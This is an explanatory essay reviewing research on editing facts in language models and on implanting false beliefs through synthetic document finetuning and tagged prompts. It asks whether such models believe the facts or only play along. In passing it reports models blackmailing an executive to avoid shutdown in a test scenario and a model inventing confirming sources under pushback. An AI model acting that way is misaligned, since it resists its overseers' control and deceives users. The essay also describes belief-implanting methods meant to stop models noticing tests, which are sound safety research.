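| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now counts, since Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe now counts |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
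| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Cohen and colleagues kept only successful edits and supporting facts that the model already got right. They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66% across models. When questions used an alias, at least 86.8% of answers were correct in every setting. But in GPT-2, ROME scored only 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of composition.

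It also scored 37.6% on relation specificity, meaning the edit spoiled most of the answers about the same subject that it should have left alone. An edit can thus be both too narrow and too broad, failing to update answers about the new sibling's family while damaging answers about Prince's mother.

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began each prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, followed by the question. This beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. GPT-3, which they could test only with the prompt, averaged 78% to 90% on the three parts of the test, though its logical generalization score was as low as 31% on popular subjects.

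ROME's design probably explains part of the difference. The question about Paisley Park Records doesn't contain Prince's name, so the key that triggers the edit may never appear at the edited layer. "Prince Roger Nelson" presumably produces a similar key, which would explain why the edit works for aliases. A sentence in the context doesn't need a trigger, because every later token can attend to it.

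The mistakes differed too. In a sample of 200 failures from LLaMA, the prompted model declined to answer in 71% and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 18%, compared with 45% and 34.5% after ROME. Declining is often sensible when the question concerns an imaginary sibling. By contrast, after ROME had changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine. Nothing in the edit supports that claim, though it looks like a consequence of the edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models invent plausible facts like this one.

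The prompt's higher scores don't show that the model accepted the new fact, because "Imagine that" is only an instruction to suppose it. The comparison also uses old models, and most of the facts in it are false.

### Better prompts and better weight changes

A prompt can include worked examples along with the new fact. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023) uses three kinds of example and calls the method IKE. As *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, "copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples apply it to a reworded question, and "retain" examples show a similar question whose answer should stay the same. Together, the examples show the model which answers an edit should change and which it should leave alone. The 2023 paper reports success rates on GPT-J close to those of methods that change the weights, with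 far fewer side effects.

The 2025 paper reran IKE on Llama-2-7B. The model gave the new answer 99.6% of the time and handled rewordings almost as well, but it scored 70.8% on questions that required using the new fact and 64.1% on facts that should have stayed the same. So prompting also changes answers it shouldn't, even when the prompt includes examples meant to prevent this.

Edits supplied in the prompt also take up space. *EVEDIT* (2024) found that prompting worked best for a few edits but fell behind fine-tuning at 59 edits. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) reports the same problem with IKE, in a comparison with its own method, which handles a thousand edits without a long prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts than those of 2023, so length is less of a limit, but a longer prompt can still distract a model.

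Weight changes have improved most where they imitate the effect of a prompt. Snell and colleagues had already tried this on CounterFact with context distillation, and matched the prompted model on paraphrases but did slightly worse on neighbouring facts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, have the model write questions that a document might help to answer, and answer them with the document present. They then train added weights in the feed-forward blocks to give the same answers without the document. Their main measure is the share of the document's benefit that survives its removal:

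$$\text{consolidation rate} = \frac{\text{score after the update} - \text{score before}}{\text{score with the document} - \text{score before}}$$

If a model scores 10% alone, 90% with the document and 81% after the update, the update keeps 71 of the 80 points the document added, a rate of 89%. After 50 successive edits to a model with 14 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues' method reached 88.9%, while AlphaEdit reached 22.7%. Both largely preserved performance on other questions (99.8% and 96.0% of the original score). Zhang and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method, and they chose documents that helped the model a lot. Even so, the result suggests that prompting can still work much better than a direct edit in a recent model.

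Ripple effects remain a research problem in 2026. The title of *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) suggests one approach, optimising a fact together with its neighbourhood.

### Which other facts should change?

All these scores depend on someone knowing the right answers after an edit. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical definition, which requires answers that logically depend on the new fact to agree with it and answers that depend on unrelated knowledge to stay identical. Much of what a person knows is related to a new fact but doesn't logically depend on it, so this definition doesn't cover it.

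Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing faces an old problem about how to revise beliefs rationally and lacks the means to solve it. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for deciding which possibility is closest to the actual world. The right answer also depends on what else the model believes. An edit is usually a sentence with no source, date or conversation to help interpret it.

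The capital of Equatorial Guinea makes a good test, because it looks like a simple case. The edit says only that the capital is Ciudad de la Paz. At least three situations would make that true:

| Question | The government moved its capital in 2026 | The government renamed Malabo | Ciudad de la Paz was always the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone in Mongomo drive to the capital? | Yes | No, it is on an island | Yes |
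| Was Malabo the capital in 2020? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the training text wrong about the capital in 2020? | No | No | Yes |

A model that already knows of a mainland town called Ciudad de la Paz can more or less rule out the second situation, but a model that doesn't know of it can't, so the two could rationally respond to the same edit differently. Neither can tell from the edit alone whether the fact is new or the old books were wrong.

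The argument therefore holds in this case, but it is a stronger objection to bare edits than to revision in general. The news report answers all three questions, because it gives a date and quotes the decree. A person who heard only the bare sentence would be as uncertain as the model. Some responses would be wrong in every column, such as a reply that names two different cities as the current capital. Rational standards can rule out many responses without selecting a single correct set of answers.

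Hase and colleagues don't give up on standards either. They propose comparing edits with Bayes' rule in an artificial world where the right probabilities are known. They trained a small model from scratch on sentences about 100,000 facts, in which some properties depend on others. A person's occupation, for example, depends on where they studied. If $u$ ranges over universities, the target for an occupation $o$ is

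$$p(o) = \sum_u p(o \mid u)\, p(u)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after an edit a model assigns a 95% probability to a person having attended a new university and 5% to the old one. If 70% of people from the new university are politicians, compared with 10% from the old one, the probability that this person is a politician should be $0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.1$, or 67%.

The edited model named the new university every time. When the edit should also have changed a dependent fact, such as the person's occupation, the model got that fact right only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. The edit didn't even reliably raise the probability the model assigned to the sentence "it is true that she studied there."

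I would be careful with the 1%. In the artificial world, every sentence about a person's job is a random draw that depends only on their university, so the job should change when the university does. In the real world, someone who has often read that a woman produces films wouldn't conclude that she is a politician because a biographer corrected her university, so a model that still called her a producer would be right. The standard is exact only because the experimenters built the world to fit it. Their model also had only 83 million weights, far too few to show what larger models can do.

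One of their objections doesn't depend on any choice of standard. The calculation behind an edit makes one output more probable without working out what else follows. Developers train models on a fixed body of text, so the models may never have learned to revise their weights rationally. That training does give them practice in using new sentences in the context, because predicting the next word often requires taking account of what the text has just said. A prompt can draw on this practice, which an edit mostly bypasses.

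### A conversation or a permanent change

Someone who learns about the decree can answer the question about driving from Mongomo, still knows where the ministries are, and remembers the move a week later. A prompt can achieve the first two for the length of a conversation. An edit lasts longer, but it corrects the answers to a narrower set of questions and damages some related knowledge. Later edits can also erase earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this with both ROME and MEMIT, although MEMIT lost almost three times fewer facts.

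I think a prompt that contains evidence comes closer to changing a belief than a direct edit to the weights does. A belief has to combine with other beliefs, and an edited answer does this badly. The edited model is more like someone who has practised a reply until it comes automatically. A prompted model loses the new answer when the conversation ends, but that doesn't count against this view, because a person can believe something today and forget it by next week.

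But the contrast depends more on how the weights are changed than on whether they are changed. ROME works from one statement, whereas Zhang and colleagues train on many uses of a document. Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on many documents that treat a claim as true implants it more deeply than AlphaEdit does.

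## Does a model told a false fact believe it or play along?

Most cakes bake at about 350°F (177°C). Slocum and colleagues tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that professional bakers use 450°F (232°C), along with frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. A recipe calling for 450°F wouldn't show whether the model believed the claim, was working from an assumption or was playing a part.

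To tell belief from playing along, the researchers measure belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They check whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it still affirms the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact the way they represent true statements.

### Twenty-four false facts

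The cake claim is one of 24, which the researchers sort by plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What the model knows against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution | Reports of the real event |
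| After the training cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, Assad's government crushed the uprising in Syria | Nothing |

The grading is rough. It gives the same grade to a baking temperature of 450°F, which someone who never bakes could easily accept, and to the claim that 2+2 gives different results in different places. The probability that the unaltered model gave to the false answer in a two-option question predicted how well fine-tuning would implant a fact better than the grade did, with an $r^2$ of about 0.6 on most measures.

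Each fact comes with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. These details settle some of the questions that changing the fact alone would leave open, such as whether a different law of gravity changes the length of a year. The researchers implanted the facts by three methods, including the most persuasive of twenty system prompts and the weight-editing method AlphaEdit, for which they had to split the paragraphs into single sentences.

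The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for each type, and then writes and revises the documents, which average about 500 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, training it to predict each next token as in its original training. They put a short tag in front of every synthetic document so that the model would associate talking about cakes with the tag and not bring them up in every conversation.

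Variety mattered more than repetition. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions and much worse on related tasks. By contrast, it made almost no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. A careful reader would care who had written 40,000 articles about cakes, so the way SDF creates a belief doesn't look much like weighing evidence. (Helton's condition concerns how a belief can be revised, not how it began, so this alone doesn't disqualify it.)

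### From oven temperatures to repair budgets

To test how far the cake claim affects other answers, the researchers asked the model for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The claim affects the estimate only through several steps, such as hotter ovens wearing out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted a world where the claim is true or the real world, and the researchers excluded replies that did not clearly fit either.

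Facts from a system prompt and facts from SDF both generalized widely, while facts from AlphaEdit mostly did not. The practical tasks were harder for egregious facts, the group that includes the cake claim, under both successful methods.

Some published replies show how similar the prompted model and the SDF model can be. One of the subtle false facts is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, both models recommended it and cited the same invented researcher, brain scans and hedge fund in almost the same words. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments on both sides and never mentioned Fibonacci. A model that uses a fact in related reasoning is therefore doing more than parroting it, but this doesn't show whether the model believes the fact or is only assuming it.

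### Telling the model that something is false

The methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model in a system prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. The researchers also used the four-turn debate against a second model.

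Models given false facts in a prompt often stopped asserting them. When asked about Kansas after the warning, the prompted model correctly replied that voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. SDF models mostly kept asserting their false facts in all these tests, except for some of the egregious ones.

The warning means nearly the same thing as "leaving the quiz aside", so a model that had only been assuming the fact ought to drop it at that point, and the collapse isn't necessarily a failure. Sticking with the false fact isn't always a success either, because the warning was true and a good reasoner in the SDF model's position should have become at least a little less sure.

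The debates are hard to score for a different reason. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent mainly argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to change the law at once. That is a bad argument, and the SDF model was right to resist it. The prompted model eventually called its own story "problematic" but never stated that the amendment had failed, so it seems to have yielded to pressure without reverting to what it had learned in training.

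Giving the model more time to reason barely reduced its false answers. The researchers used SDF to implant six facts, including the cake claim, in Qwen3-32B, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one example it noted that 350°F is common advice, compared the two temperatures, and settled on 450°F. That choice is understandable, because the implanted story is about what professionals do, and the model can't test either temperature and can only compare one body of text with another.

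The result for gravity is less coherent. A model implanted with a false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this is an in-between case of belief, because the model has some of the dispositions of a believer and some of a sceptic.

SDF models gave up the implanted fact far more often when a search tool returned a detailed account of the real world than when someone pointed out contradictions. This shows that an implanted fact is open to revision, and a belief should likewise resist bare doubt and give way to a good source. But the result doesn't show that the model can tell a good source from a bad one. When the researchers had the search return the false account to the unaltered Llama, it misled Llama about as much, for most kinds of fact, as the true account had corrected the SDF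 model.

### Two probes and two verdicts

A linear probe computes a score from the activations $h$,

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and classifies a statement as true if $s$ is positive. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements that put things into categories, for instance that a certain airline is a company. None of them had anything to do with the implanted facts. They then applied the probe to two-option questions about those facts. For the cake claim, such a question would offer 350°F and 450°F, and the implant would count as successful only if the probe classified "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

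By this measure, false facts from both prompts and SDF looked true in most cases, except for the most egregiously false ones. This is surprising for the prompted facts, because the model had abandoned them so readily.

The researchers also built a stricter, adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used another 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. Unlike the standard probe, it was trained on many implanted falsehoods labelled "false", and it could use any direction in the activations that picked them out. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, whichever method was used to implant them. The exceptions were SDF falsehoods about recent events, namely all those from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before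 it.

Both verdicts can be right about the same activations. Suppose a model represents each statement by two numbers. The first tracks whether the model treats the statement as true, and the second how much surprise its training text expressed.

| Statement | Activations | Standard score (first number) | Adversarial score (first minus twice the second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
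| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted truth | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The adversarial probe classifies every statement correctly, but the model still treats the implanted falsehood as true. The probe has detected a trace of how the model learned the claim. Similarly, a person may remember which of their beliefs came from a tabloid without doubting any of them.

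An adversarial probe probably responded partly to traces left by the synthetic documents. These documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, and when the researchers broke the probe down into simpler features, some responded to whether a text described something normal. Including implanted truths in the training controls for traces that all synthetic documents share, but not for traces that are stronger in documents about falsehoods. Such traces don't explain other features as easily. Some responded to false statements, and one responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling round the Moon, so the model may store some implanted facts a little like hypothetical scenarios.

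The standard probe has the opposite weakness. If a system prompt states that bakers use 450°F, then "450°F" is the right answer within that conversation, and a probe trained on right and wrong answers may detect only which answer is right in context. In line with this, the warning about false fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores more for prompted facts than for SDF facts.

Slocum and colleagues write that the model's activations indicate that it "knows" prompted facts are false. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the standard probe classified most of those facts as true, and the adversarial probe also separated most facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) from genuine ones. The two probes also ran on models of different sizes, and the smaller model had forty facts implanted at once.

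### One training run for every fact

SDF needs a new set of documents and a new training run for each fact. That is a problem for safety researchers who need to study how a model behaves under many different beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) try to train a single model that believes whatever fact is placed in a special tag in its system prompt.

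They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF. As before, a language model writes documents that treat a false fact as true, but now each document comes after a tag containing its fact. If $D_f$ is the set of documents about fact $f$, the training looks for weights that maximise

$$\sum_f \sum_{d \in D_f} \log p_\theta(d \mid f)$$

Ordinary SDF trains on only one fact $f$ and leaves it out of the context, so the weights have to store it. Here the fact is always in the context, so the model can learn to continue text as if any tagged fact were common knowledge. In the toy network from earlier, this is like training a large $w_c$ that applies only to statements inside the tag.

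They trained the main model, Qwen3-8B, on about a thousand facts, with up to 500 documents for each. They added documents about true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. They then tested the model on facts not used in training.

The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies that act on the tagged fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. This is meant to exclude models that merely go along with the prompt, but it is strict. Someone who read about the decree in Equatorial Guinea in a newspaper could believe it completely and still mention the newspaper. The measure may therefore understate belief in facts from after the training cutoff, since the prompt is the model's only source for them. Those facts did worse than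 ordinary SDF in every test of related reasoning.

On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase after the first 100 facts added about 0.1. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.54 after 100 facts for replies that never cite the prompt, so the higher figures may include some replies that do.

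The same language model wrote the training facts and these test facts, which could make the test too easy. With false claims from two public datasets, one built from Cohen and colleagues' edits, belief started much lower, at about 0.16 after 100 training facts, but rose to about 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, did worse in at least one respect. It acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly just following the tag.

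### Pushback, and a reward for keeping quiet

The models asserted the false facts less consistently when challenged. In one test, the user asks whether the tagged fact is accurate, then asks "Are you sure?", and finally claims to have checked authoritative references that state the opposite. Over 80 facts, the original model asserted the fact at both the start and the end in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. In a separate comparison, models trained on a single fact with ordinary SDF kept asserting it more often.

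A high score here isn't clearly good. The user's final objection cites no source, so it deserves only a little weight. But in one conversation, where the tag gave the wrong year for Netflix's founding, the model answered that objection by saying that reputable sources confirmed the date, though it had consulted none. In another, the tag said Apple was a Seattle company founded in 1995, and the model explained away the real headquarters in Cupertino by inventing a 2006 rebranding. This is thorough reasoning from a premise, but it would let the model keep almost any claim.

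Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies that acted on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. Survival under pushback rose from 47% to 55%, and the model almost matched ordinary SDF on some tests of related reasoning.

They warn that this makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the reward is nearly the same as the measure. A model could learn to stop writing "the provided facts state" without believing the facts. One failed early version reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, so it had nowhere to mention the tag. Later versions also had to match the original model's replies to ordinary questions, which prevented this collapse, but they could still have learned to leave out the phrase without believing the facts.

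### Looking for the word "false" in the activations

Because they couldn't rely on replies alone, Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, a method that Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. The earlier readings from intermediate layers simply skipped the layers that remained. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activations by a matrix $J_\ell$, which approximates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the final activations:

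$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The researchers counted how many of the ten most probable tokens were on a list of words such as "wrong", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents. The table gives the average count over the middle layers just after the model reads the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
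| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The original model's activations evidently indicate that something is wrong with a false fact, while the prompt-conditioned model's activations show almost no sign of this. This is better evidence of belief than a reply that doesn't object to the fact, because the reward didn't depend on the activations.

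The absence of this signal doesn't prove that the model believes the statement, since a reader absorbed in a novel doesn't keep thinking "false" either. Training may also have weakened the signal in general. For plainly false statements in the system prompt but outside the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Refitting the lens to each trained model didn't change the results, so the drop isn't just a fault in the lens.

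The lens also predicted behaviour poorly within a single model. In the prompt-conditioned model, the number of falsity words for a fact had no relation to whether that fact survived pushback (a correlation of 0.03). After reinforcement learning the correlation was moderate (−0.37), and facts with more falsity words tended to resist pushback less.

Ordinary SDF can implant more than the intended belief, by making a model more likely to accept that unfamiliar things exist. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average 0.8% chance of being real. After SDF on a single false fact, the average was 34.3%, compared with 11.6% after the prompt-conditioned version. Confidence in real things hardly changed.

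### Facts that a model knows but doesn't use

Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report a different difficulty with SDF in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, which draws on their work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their models, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, often recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but ignored it during a task where it mattered.

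For example, a model might learn that European regulators prefer defensive programming (code that guards against unexpected errors) but not apply this when asked to rewrite a program in the language TypeScript. Writing documents about what the regulators want in TypeScript helped, but it also makes success less impressive, because the model no longer has to connect the general fact with a new case itself. An integrated belief, in Stich's sense, would combine freely with other beliefs without such documents.

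Højmark and Scheurer also left out the tag in front of the documents and, in some experiments, left out the ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues had added both because their models kept bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. It seems hard to train a model to bring up a fact only when it is relevant, as people do with most of what they know.

A model that fails to use a fact may still believe it, since people also forget to apply things they firmly believe. The training can also damage a model. Between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's replies trailed off into random text, and some of the models declined in general ability.

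### Assuming, playing a part and believing

Slocum and colleagues ran two experiments that help distinguish believing a false fact from playing along with it. In one, they told an unaltered Llama to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, it gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did, which suggests that it had been playing along.

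The other experiment changed the training. The researchers began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The trained model still treated the false facts as true, except for the egregious ones. The researchers also trained a model on conversations under a standing instruction to pretend that the fact was true. This model stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instruction. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it had associated the false material with a role, so its ordinary answers did not change, but this explanation is a guess.

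These results suggest a way to distinguish assumptions, roles and beliefs. A model should drop an assumption when someone withdraws it. It can maintain a role when asked "Are you sure?", since playing a role includes staying in character, but it should drop the role when the stakes become real. A belief should persist after someone withdraws the assumption and when the stakes are real, but change in response to good evidence.

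By these standards, facts from a system prompt mostly worked as assumptions. Plausible SDF facts came closest to beliefs, since models kept them after the warning and when the answer could do harm, and gave them up when shown a detailed search result. The cake claim falls somewhere between the two. Qwen kept it through long reasoning, but models most often gave up facts of its grade under criticism, and the standard probe least often classified them as true.

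With prompt-conditioned SDF, it is harder to tell whether the model believes a fact or is playing along. A model that is only assuming a fact often mentions where it came from, but the reinforcement learning removed those mentions. Sutradhar and Roger didn't test a case in which a false answer would hurt someone. The nearest was a scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Adding a tagged fact that the mailbox was real made no clear difference, with blackmail in 8 of 120 runs compared with 13 of 120 without it. But the model had rarely suspected a test even without the fact, so the fact had little to change, and the researchers don't claim that the model believed it.

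A useful further test would be to give the model a search result that contradicts the tagged fact. If detailed evidence could overturn the fact, as it did with SDF facts, the fact would at least be revisable. If the model kept the fact whatever the search returned, but dropped it once the tag was removed, it would be obeying the tag.
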